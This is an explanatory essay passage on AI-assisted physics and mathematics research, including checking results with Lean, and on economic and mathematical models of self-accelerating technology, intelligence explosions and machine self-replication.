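With this method he gets a finite value for a process in which two gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, appear and disappear. The usual method expands the answer in powers of the strength of gravity before adding up, and gets infinity. A toy sum shows how the order of the steps can matter. The sum of 1/(k(1 + gk)) over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on is finite for any positive g, and exactly 1 when g = 1. But the first step of an expansion sets g to zero, which leaves 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, and that sum grows without limit.

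Chandrasekaran also recovers the accepted formula for black hole entropy, a small correction to it that another physicist had found by a different method, and Einstein's equations in the appropriate limit. These checks are reassuring, but string theory also reproduces the entropy formula for some black holes, so matching that formula can't show which theory is right. The theory describes gravity without matter, so it would need to be extended to describe our universe.

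Physicists reacted coolly. General relativity requires the laws of physics to be the same in all coordinate systems. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) reports a critic's objection that the paper assumes this symmetry as an axiom without proving that any consistent theory satisfies all its axioms. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports more reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim thinks the paper solves none of the serious problems, and says Claude found more than ten faults in it when he asked it for a review. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objects that the paper contains no testable hypotheses. Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed by the amount of work, which he thinks would once have taken years.

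Chandrasekaran credits Astra with help on "several of the calculations and proofs", over many months and about 400 million tokens (fragments of text that a model processes). According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he said in a talk in October that the scientist's role is to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge whether an answer matters. So a person proposed this theory and used a machine for much of the work of developing it.

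### Why progress is fastest where checking is cheap

AI has advanced faster where people can check results more easily. Easy checking simplifies reinforcement learning and makes very frequent failures tolerable.

Suppose that one in a thousand attempts at a problem succeeds, and that each attempt costs $3, about what Astra's answers cost in Raju's test. If checking an attempt costs ten cents, each confirmed success costs about $3,100. If each check takes a physicist a week, at $2,000, a confirmed success costs about $2 million. If attempts became a hundred times cheaper, a confirmed success would cost about $130 with the ten-cent check but still about $2 million with the physicist.

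Mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof at very little cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the system spent 88 hours on the problem and another 17 producing the Lean version, which anyone can now check. Physicists have begun to use Lean too. In March 2026, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) gave a Lean proof that the simplest quantum field theory, whose particles never interact, satisfies the standard axioms. The Yang–Mills code followed seven months later.

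But Lean can only check that a conclusion follows from its premises. Finding out whether the premises are true of nature takes experiments. Experiments with laser pulses on rubidium are inexpensive, but testing quantum gravity would need energies that no accelerator can reach. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) argues that physics varies so much in its scale, equipment and standards of evidence that machine learning spreads through it unevenly. On this reasoning, tabletop experiments that a machine can run overnight should speed up well before particle physics does.

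Even in mathematics, people have to do some of the checking. They must confirm that the formal statement matches the question and judge whether the answer matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Mistakes happen at this stage. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found the solutions in published papers. A year later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code is still a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

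Scientists in other fields have noticed the same shift towards checking. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. They conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. These are scientists' own impressions, but counts of papers in theoretical physics fit them. From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30 percent more papers on high-energy theory to the main online archive than a year earlier. No annual rise in the previous two decades had exceeded 8 percent. Understanding AI found that nobody has time to read all the papers.

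AI can take over some of the checking. If an AI reviewer threw out 99 percent of the wrong attempts in the example above and kept the right one, the physicist would have to check only about eleven attempts. The cost of each success would drop from $2 million to about $25,000, plus the cost of the reviewer. Astra already finds mistakes in nearly every old paper that the physicist Andreas Karch gives it. But AI reviewers would have to be much stricter than the automated judge in the freelance tests.

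### Has an experiment confirmed a law that an AI proposed?

Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, makes the sceptic's case. Observations can test a physical theory but never prove it, so no computer can settle a question about nature by itself, and "neither will a theorist with a pencil". General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, but physicists still wanted it to predict something new. Eclipse observations in 1919 then confirmed its prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight. By that standard AI has achieved very little, since none of the cases above includes a new basic law that a machine proposed and an experiment then confirmed. The force between dust grains comes closest, but there the network was describing data that people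 had already collected.

Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, argues in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the successes don't carry over to quantum gravity. Work on Yang–Mills theory had a fixed target, a known strategy and a computer that could check the answer line by line. Quantum gravity has none of these, he says, and choosing the right physical principles is a different task from proving a stated theorem.

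One reply is that it is too early to tell. An eclipse confirmed general relativity about four years after the theory was published, but the Higgs boson was predicted in 1964 and not found until 2012. Machines that can do this sort of theory have existed for only a year or two, so we would expect no confirmed laws yet even if one of their proposals were correct. Human theorists have also worked on quantum gravity for most of a century without a confirmed result, and we don't conclude from this that people can't do physics.

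The reply rebuts the claim that machines will never find a law, but the sceptic's point about speed still stands. If the delay comes from waiting decades for an experiment, cleverer theorists can shorten it only by finding predictions that existing instruments can test. Kevin Goldstein, a colleague of Jejjala's, holds both views. He expects the world's best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, but thinks a unified theory is unlikely in the near future because the experiments are out of reach.

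### How much did people still do?

No machine in these cases carried out an order as broad as "find new physics" with "no further human input". Machines have done so with narrower orders. Raju's problems each needed one prompt and no further help, although each was only about a day's work for an expert. The Navier–Stokes agents did vastly more work, but people had given them a problem that mathematicians had already stated precisely and broken down into versions.

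Choosing the problem for a machine helps it a great deal, because this rules out nearly everything else it might have spent its time on. Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* gives a specific example. In 2016 Yuen proved a result in quantum information theory and left a stronger version open. He tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger version in 2026 without much progress, and about a month later OpenAI had a proof from a newer model. The newer model did the work of proving the theorem, but the question still came from Yuen.

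Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a small trial in which a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then left them to pick a topic and write a paper together. They had a draft within hours, but people spent weeks checking its calculations. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an open-ended order. Raju thinks that today's models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth asking, and OpenAI's researchers said the same about their agents.

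A fairer trial would give a machine a laboratory like Wright's, a budget and only the order to find new physics. Claude's rubidium experiment has the right equipment, but Claude's human colleagues chose rubidium as its subject. Wright expects an AI to design an experiment soon that no human can understand. If that happens, physicists will have to decide whether a result they can repeat but not explain counts as science.

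## When does technology that speeds up its own progress run away?

When technology speeds up its own progress, that progress can run away, settle into steady growth, or gradually slow down. Economists and computer scientists have studied these outcomes with one short equation.

### Three kinds of growth from one equation

Let A be the level of technology, for example the amount of computing that a dollar buys. The speed at which A rises, written dA/dt, depends on A itself:

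dA/dt = k × A^r

The number k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how much existing technology helps people or machines produce more of it. Economists call r an *elasticity*, the percentage by which a result changes when one of its causes changes by 1 percent. If A rises by 1 percent, progress speeds up by about r percent.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is k × A^(r − 1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, though it never reaches zero. If r is exactly 1, the rate is always k, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the rate rises as A rises, which is *super-exponential* growth. The table shows what happens when k is 1 and A starts at 1.

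| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 3.3 | 7.0 | 27 | 4.6 million |
| 3.33 | 7.1 | 28 | 10 billion |

With r = 1.3, the model reaches infinity after 1/0.3 years, or about 3.33. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called *singular*. The first doubling takes about 0.63 years, and each one after that takes 81 percent as long as the one before. The doubling times are 0.63, 0.51, 0.41 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 3.33 years. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, so the total time has no limit.

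In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote that he was surprised that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then showed that any exponent r above 1 produces one. If k is 1 and A starts at 1, the singularity comes after 1/(r − 1) years, which is ten years for r = 1.1 and a hundred for r = 1.01. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the formula for any starting point and any k. Doubling k halves the wait, but no value of k can turn fading growth into singular growth.

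### People as the accelerating technology

The longest record of anything like r above 1 comes from human population. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer made two assumptions. The first is that an invention takes the same effort to create however many people use it, so a larger population produces more inventions that everybody can share. The second is that, for most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed, so better farming soon led to more people rather than richer ones. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is the growth equation with r = 2.

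The estimates that Kremer collected roughly fit this. In 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, and the population was growing by 0.0045 percent a year. In the 1960s there were more than 3 billion, and the population was growing by 2 percent a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, whereas under exponential growth the rate would have stayed the same. There were setbacks along the way, such as the Black Death. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison helps because we can't tell from world history alone whether people drove technology or something else drove both.

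In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population over 2,000 years. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though according to Time, von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. For a while the forecast did better than most demographers' projections, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports, but from about 1993 the actual population fell behind it. When the date came, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

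Population growth began to slow long before the population fell below von Foerster's curve. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak growth rate in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). So the trend that von Foerster's group had traced back to the time of Christ ended within a few years of their paper.

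Kremer's explanation is that population takes time to catch up with technology. When technology improves quickly, incomes rise in the meantime, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Technology went on improving, but it no longer produced proportionally more inventors. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier population figures, and any r estimated from past data could likewise stop holding without warning.

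World output may not have followed one accelerating curve. Sandberg reports that Hanson's three modes of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry) fit the estimates of output better than a hyperbola, the curve that the growth equation gives when r is above 1.

### What changes when machines do the research

Machines could restore the link that broke in the 1960s, because a company can add machine researchers without waiting for anyone to be born. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works this through with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

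dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is.

λ (lambda) allows for overlapping effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If it is 0.8, they get only 74 percent more done, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend their time on coordination.

β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, then every time technology quadruples, the same team's percentage growth rate halves.

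Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − 0.5, so r is 0.5 and growth fades as in the first column of the table. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Its growth rate then settles at λ/β, or 1.6, times the growth rate of the workforce, so 2 percent more researchers every year would give about 3.2 percent more technology a year. Kremer notes that Jones's approach fits the decades after the Second World War, when productivity growth did not speed up.

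Now let AI supply all the research labour. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do, and let C be the amount of computing. The labour supply is then C × A. Putting that in place of L adds another λ to the exponent on A:

r = 1 + λ − β

With the same two numbers, r is now 1 + 0.8 − 0.5, or 1.3. Research is as difficult as before, but growth that used to fade now reaches infinity. The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.8, r would be 0.7, and progress would fade even with machines doing all the work. Whether λ is larger than β in AI research has to be measured.

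Ord points out that this model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the AI systems do more work but never become cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on becoming cleverer at any point. The model is generous in another respect, because it has no human researchers and so leaves out the period in which AI does only part of the work.

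Moravec had described that period in an earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In his model, people add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. At first people add nearly all the knowledge, and computers improve exponentially, as they had for decades. Later computers add most of it, and their speed goes to infinity in a finite time.

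The runaway is hard to see coming because Moravec's curve stays close to ordinary exponential growth until shortly before the singularity. If one unit of time is the period in which human work alone makes computers 2.7 times as fast, the curve is less than 1 percent above exponential growth five units before the singularity and 58 percent above it one unit before.

Moravec thought his assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. So he tried weaker assumptions. If total computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, progress is only exponential. If it grows with the square of knowledge, because computers get faster and there are more of them, there is a singularity again.

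### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

A common objection to all such models is that growth runs into limits. A new technology typically follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts this for any single technology. His "law" is that people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, and that when one method is exhausted, a new one takes over. By 2001, computing had passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil found that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

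Kurzweil represents this with two equations. The power of computers is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers multiplied by the money spent on them. If spending is constant, both grow exponentially. Kurzweil assumes that spending also grows exponentially, which makes the growth *double exponential*, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The formula he prints grows more slowly than that, but solving his equations does give a double exponential. For Kurzweil the Singularity is a nearly vertical stretch of the curve, on which growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

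Sandberg questions Kurzweil's assumption that spending on computers grows at its own rate, unaffected by knowledge. If better technology made the economy richer and so raised that spending, the feedback would be stronger and the equations would lead to a singularity. Kurzweil's model therefore avoids infinity because of an assumption he doesn't really defend.

The chain of S-curves also needs new methods to arrive on time. Sandberg describes a model of city growth with the same structure, in which each burst of growth ends in a shortage of resources unless an innovation lifts the limit. The larger the city, the sooner it needs the next innovation. Kurzweil's evidence that new methods do arrive on time is mostly a list of past successes, and Sandberg warns that such lists are easy to cherry-pick and favour recent events, which people remember better. Machines that replace human researchers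 would make it more plausible that the next method comes in time.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is true only because the equation restricts A to appearing as a power. If the speed of progress can be any function of A, the test for a singularity is whether A would take a finite time to climb from today's level to infinity. That time is the sum of the times taken by each tiny step in A, at the speed that applies there.

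The test gives a different result if the speed of progress is A multiplied by its own logarithm. Growth is then faster than exponential, but the time needed to reach ever higher levels of A increases without limit. A therefore grows double exponentially but stays finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm is enough to make A reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord thinks A × log A could arise in practice if the two factors had different causes. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows because they pick up ideas from one another. If that benefit rises with the logarithm of their number, their total output is A × log A. Kurzweil had defended the same formula with a similar argument, that a larger network has more users and each of them gets a little more from it. Ord concedes that the conditions are narrow, since overlapping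 effort or harder ideas could easily push growth below this level.

Growth that never reaches infinity can be faster for years than growth that does. Moravec solved a variant with growth rate A × (1 + log A), which can start at 1 like the curves in the table. After three years it has reached about 194 million, while the singular curve with r = 1.3 has reached 2,154. The singular curve overtakes it only about nine hours before reaching infinity.

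### How long one trip round the loop takes

Equations like these assume that every gain feeds back at once. Ord's main objection is that real feedback loops take time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. AI companies need months to train a new model, and the model can't help design its successor until it exists. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

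If r = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, the equation makes A infinite after one year when gains feed back at once. Now suppose that each generation takes a year, and that the gain over that year is the square of A at its start. A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. Growth is super-exponential, since the growth rate rises from 100 percent in the first year to 4,200 percent in the fourth. But A is still finite after any number of years, because each year adds a finite amount, however large.

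So a singularity needs the generation time to shrink. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described how that might happen in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it would halve every two years, and that cheaper computers would then make it possible to run still more artificial scientists.

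In Ord's simplified version, AI does the work of doubling computer speeds. Each doubling also makes the AI twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on, and infinitely many doublings take 4 years in total.

Solomonoff's own calculation also included money. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting prices, as much research capacity as the entire human computer-science community, research capacity in his equations reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought it very likely that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. He compared the effect to mankind receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single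 year.

### Ord's Singularity Theorem

Whether technology runs away depends on how fast the generation time shrinks. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time passes five years at the 83rd generation and ten years at the 12,367th. The total grows without limit, so only a finite number of generations happen before any given date. If the second generation instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on, then all of the infinitely many generations together take only about 1.64 years.

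Ord's Singularity Theorem says that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The times of all the generations add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
2. The gains from all the generations add up without limit.

Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and every generation multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Despite these enormous gains, there is no singularity. In the second, the times shrink very slightly faster and the gains dwindle as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but there is a singularity after about a century if the first generation takes a year.

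Forecasters often quote a *doubling time*, which depends on both how long a generation takes and how much it adds. In the example with yearly steps, A takes a full year to double at first and only a few weeks by the fifth year, even though the generation time stays the same. So a doubling time that shrinks toward zero is evidence of super-exponential growth, but not of a singularity. Ord suggests that policymakers could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

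### Why there is probably a floor

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI research take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Others take months, such as finding a better way to train a model. Redesigning the scaffold around a model can take seconds, but improves only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold without changing the model inside would presumably soon run out of improvements.

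If every generation takes at least some minimum time, singular growth is impossible, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Growth can still be super-exponential. If the percentage improvement increases with each generation, the growth rate will keep rising even when every generation takes the same time. If the percentage stays the same, growth settles into an exponential, though perhaps a very fast one.

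The argument doesn't establish the minimum time a generation must take. A minimum of a year would keep AI progress within a familiar range, unless the gains per generation grew enormously. A minimum of an hour would also rule out infinite progress in a finite time, but progress could still be so fast that hardly anyone would notice the difference.

It is also hard to tell from data which kind of growth is under way. Jafari and colleagues propose that AI operators track how progress speeds up as capability rises, and use the resulting estimate of r to judge whether a runaway is possible. Their theorem is sound, but it requires r to stay above 1 as capability keeps rising, and past records can't show that it will. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because faster growth in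 one range can offset slow growth in another. He gives the example of capability growing by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Under the standard equation, that would look like the approach to a singularity, but if the pattern continued, the curve would never reach infinity. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

### Some measures can reach infinity harmlessly

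So far A has been whatever the modeller chose to measure, and Ord warns that some choices produce an infinity that means very little. One such choice is the average number of tasks that a machine completes between failures. Suppose that a machine fails at 4 percent of its tasks, and that its failure rate drops by one percentage point a year. It completes 25 tasks per failure at first, 33 after a year, 50 after two years and 100 after three. After four years it never fails, and the measure is infinite. Over the same four years, the share of tasks it does correctly rises from 96 to 100 percent.

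Physicists have met this situation with black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, had infinities at the edge and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the edge came only from the choice of coordinates, and changing the coordinates does not remove the one at the centre.

METR's time horizon, the usual measure of how much work an agent can do unattended, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. It would become infinite if an agent did every task of the kind METR sets without failing, but that agent might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas. Unlimited computing power could also have a narrow effect, and Ord doubts that it would help much in fields where computers can't score the answers.

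Many other changes of measure make no difference to whether growth is singular. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether growth is exponential therefore depends partly on the scale. But if it reached infinity on one of these two scales, it would also do so on the other, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

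### An explosion that levels off

Real growth would also meet a ceiling. The simplest equation for this is the logistic one:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

K is the upper limit on A. While A is far below K, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. The growth rate has halved by the time A reaches half of K, and A then approaches K without ever passing it. Ord shows that super-exponential growth can level off in much the same way.

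He lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. The solar system has only one star, and growth beyond it would be slow. Sandberg similarly notes that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time, so its resources could not grow exponentially forever.

Other ceilings may be much lower. Even the best possible silicon chips and neural networks may fall far short of what physics allows, and there may not be enough data to teach some skills. Jafari and colleagues add the limits of a particular data centre, such as its power supply, cooling and speed of moving data. These limits can stop a runaway long before the laws of physics would, but a company can often raise them by building another data centre.

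Ord combines the floor and the ceiling in one scenario, which he considers quite plausible:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research, and the generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so this phase is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at the speed of machines.
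4. AI nears its ceiling, and growth slows and stops.

An example shows how large such a finite explosion could be. If capability, A, doubles in 24 months, then in 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, it reaches 32 times its starting level after nearly four years. If no doubling can take less than one month, A then doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 in a year. With a ceiling of a million times the starting level, A gets close to the ceiling about 15 months after monthly doubling begins. The whole explosion takes a little over five years, and more than nine-tenths of the total rise happens in the last few months.

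Very fast change does not require the super-exponential phase. Ord points out that if AI made its own development run ten times faster, without altering the shape of the curve, each year would bring what would otherwise have been a decade of progress. The same speedup across all technology would be a Singularity-like phase, even with r below 1.

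## Could a Singularity-like phase come without self-improving machines?

Output or technology could grow ten times faster than in recent decades even if no machine ever designed a better one. Machines that improve at a constant pace could surpass people and take over their work. Companies could run millions of copies of machines that are as capable as skilled workers. Machines could also build more machines of the same quality, which is self-replication rather than self-improvement. These routes differ mainly in how long the fast growth would last.

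### Overtaking people at a steady pace

Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", a sketch he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, in which progress never speeds up. Suppose human ability stays at 100 on some scale, while machine ability starts at 10 and rises by 5 points a year. The machines reach 100 after 18 years and 105 a year later. For most of that time people notice little, because a machine that scores 40 is little more use to an employer than one that scores 20. Then the machines cross the narrow range of human ability within a few years. Sandberg quotes Vinge, who answered "Yes, but only briefly" when asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

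A machine's effect on the economy depends on its cost. Suppose a machine that can do a $50,000-a-year job costs $1.6 million a year to run, and the cost halves every two years. For ten years hardly anybody uses it. Then it costs the same as the worker, and two years later it costs half as much.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a growth model on this idea. He assumed that invention never speeds up, with general technology improving by 1 percent a year and computer prices halving every two years, both before and after machines become cheap enough to replace workers. In the model, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year while people do the work, doubling every 16 years. Once machines can do it, output grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

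Hanson calls his numbers conservative, but his result depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If prices stay constant in his equation, growth after the machines arrive is about 4.3 percent, the same as before. He assumes diminishing returns, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71 percent. Adding more machines therefore can't sustain fast growth unless something keeps getting cheaper.

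### A jump from copying capable workers

Trammell and Korinek estimate in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. By then, the stock of computing power had doubled about every ten months for six years.

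In the Jones model of research, extra researchers raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. The size of the gain depends on λ/β, the ratio of how well researchers work in parallel to how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one-third for the economy as a whole. At that value, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology about 26 percent better than it would otherwise have been, which is about 12 years of progress at 2 percent a year. A thousand times as many researchers would eventually make it ten times better.

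If λ is 0.8, 18 times as much research would make technology advance ten times as fast, or 20 percent a year instead of 2. But with λ/β at one-third, that rate would halve in about two years as the easier ideas ran out, unless companies kept adding virtual researchers. If computing power kept doubling every ten months and a fixed share of it went to research, growth in the same model would settle at about 32 percent a year. That would count as a Singularity-like phase, even though the virtual researchers never got any smarter.

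Such a phase would probably not last long, because people still have to build the chips. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at under 2 percent of US output, so it could grow about fiftyfold before it absorbed all output. If all the growth came from more spending, doubling every ten months would reach that limit in under five years, although better chips would delay it. Trammell and Korinek show that in the very long run, automated research would only raise technology's growth rate from a third of the population's growth rate to a half. They conclude that automating research alone has an ambiguous effect. It could still matter a great deal if the burst lasted long enough for the virtual researchers to invent robots that could replace people in factories.

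### Machines that build more machines

An extra lathe is not much use today without somebody to operate it. This is why rich countries can't grow much faster by saving more. They would soon have more machines than workers. Suppose instead that machines do all the work, including the work of making machines. Output is then

output = a × K

where K is the stock of machines and a is how much one unit of machinery produces in a year. People put a share s of output into new machines, and a share d of the existing stock wears out each year. The stock therefore grows at the rate

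growth = s·a − d

As an illustration, let a be 0.8, s be 0.3 and d be 0.08. A hundred machines produce output worth 80 machines in a year. Their owners turn 30 percent of that output into 24 new machines, and 8 old ones wear out, so the stock rises from 100 to 116. At that growth rate of 16 percent a year, output doubles in under five years, even though the new machines are no better than the ones that built them.

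Growth of 16 percent a year is about five times the recent rate, but it falls short of a Singularity-like phase. Suppose, though, that machines do no research and human engineers raise *a* by a steady 2 percent a year, roughly the rate at which technology has raised workers' productivity in rich countries. After 35 years, *a* will have doubled to 1.6, and the stock of machines will grow by 0.3 × 1.6 − 0.08, or 40 percent a year.

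Output grows slightly faster than the number of machines because output per machine also rises. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give output's growth rate as g + s·a − d, where g is the growth rate of a. The table applies their formula to three saving rates.

| Year | Output growth, saving 20% | Saving 30% | Saving 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% | 34% |
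| 10 | 14% | 23% | 43% |
| 20 | 18% | 30% | 53% |
| 35 | 26% | 42% | 74% |

The saving rate matters as much as the machines do. At a rate of 50 percent the fast phase begins at once, at 30 percent it begins after about 20 years, and at 20 percent it has not begun after 35. Aghion and colleagues call this super-exponential but never infinite growth a "Type I" growth explosion, and singular growth "Type II".

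Trammell and Korinek survey this literature, putting many of its models into a common form, and find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. This is the firmest result in their review, and it reverses the emphasis of Good, who expected the explosion to start in research. As long as factories need people, better technology only makes a limited workforce more productive, but once they don't, output can compound even if technology stops improving. People might save less when returns are high, but Trammell and Korinek show that, on the usual assumptions about savers, this can't cancel the acceleration as long as a keeps rising.

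Their review also suggests that this economy could arrive without a breakthrough in AI that makes machine workers cheap. As a country gets richer, it has more equipment per worker, and wages rise until they justify building even an expensive robot. In one of their models, if a third of income goes to the owners of capital, a robot that replaces one worker becomes worth building when equipment per worker is worth half the robot's price. A $1 million robot would be worth building once each worker had $500,000 of equipment. Somebody must still know how to make a robot that can do the whole job, even if it is expensive.

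Growth in the number of robots doesn't by itself show that they are replicating. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, start from an estimate of about 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and a scenario of a billion in 2050. The number would have to double every 18 months, yet in their baseline, factories run by people make all the robots. Robots start to multiply themselves only when they produce replacements faster than they wear out. In the example above, the ratio is 24 to 8, three times the threshold. Zaccone and colleagues find that this threshold holds up well when they vary their assumptions, but the date on which robots would outnumber people varies enormously.

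### How fast could industry copy itself?

The value of a in the example was made up, but economists can estimate something like it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input–output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. Making steel takes ore, electricity and machinery, and making machinery takes steel. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a set of industries can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder applies this method to 402 US industries as they were in 2017. He assumes that AI can do all human work, but that there is no recursive self-improvement or other new technology.

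He finds that physical output could double about once a year. Machine workers add little to the cost. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of round-the-clock work. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer version of the calculation, assumes that factories run day and night with normal breaks for maintenance, and adds the obstacles one at a time.

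| What the calculation includes | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 10.5 months |
| Mines and energy supplies that need twice the capital | 12 months |
| Delays in delivering equipment and putting up buildings | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

Consumption slows growth more than all the physical obstacles together. The made-up value of a also looks reasonable. With everything reinvested, the simple formula gives a growth rate of 0.72 a year (0.8 − 0.08), which is within the range of 0.61 to 0.85 that the tables give with free labour, depending on how intensively the factories run.

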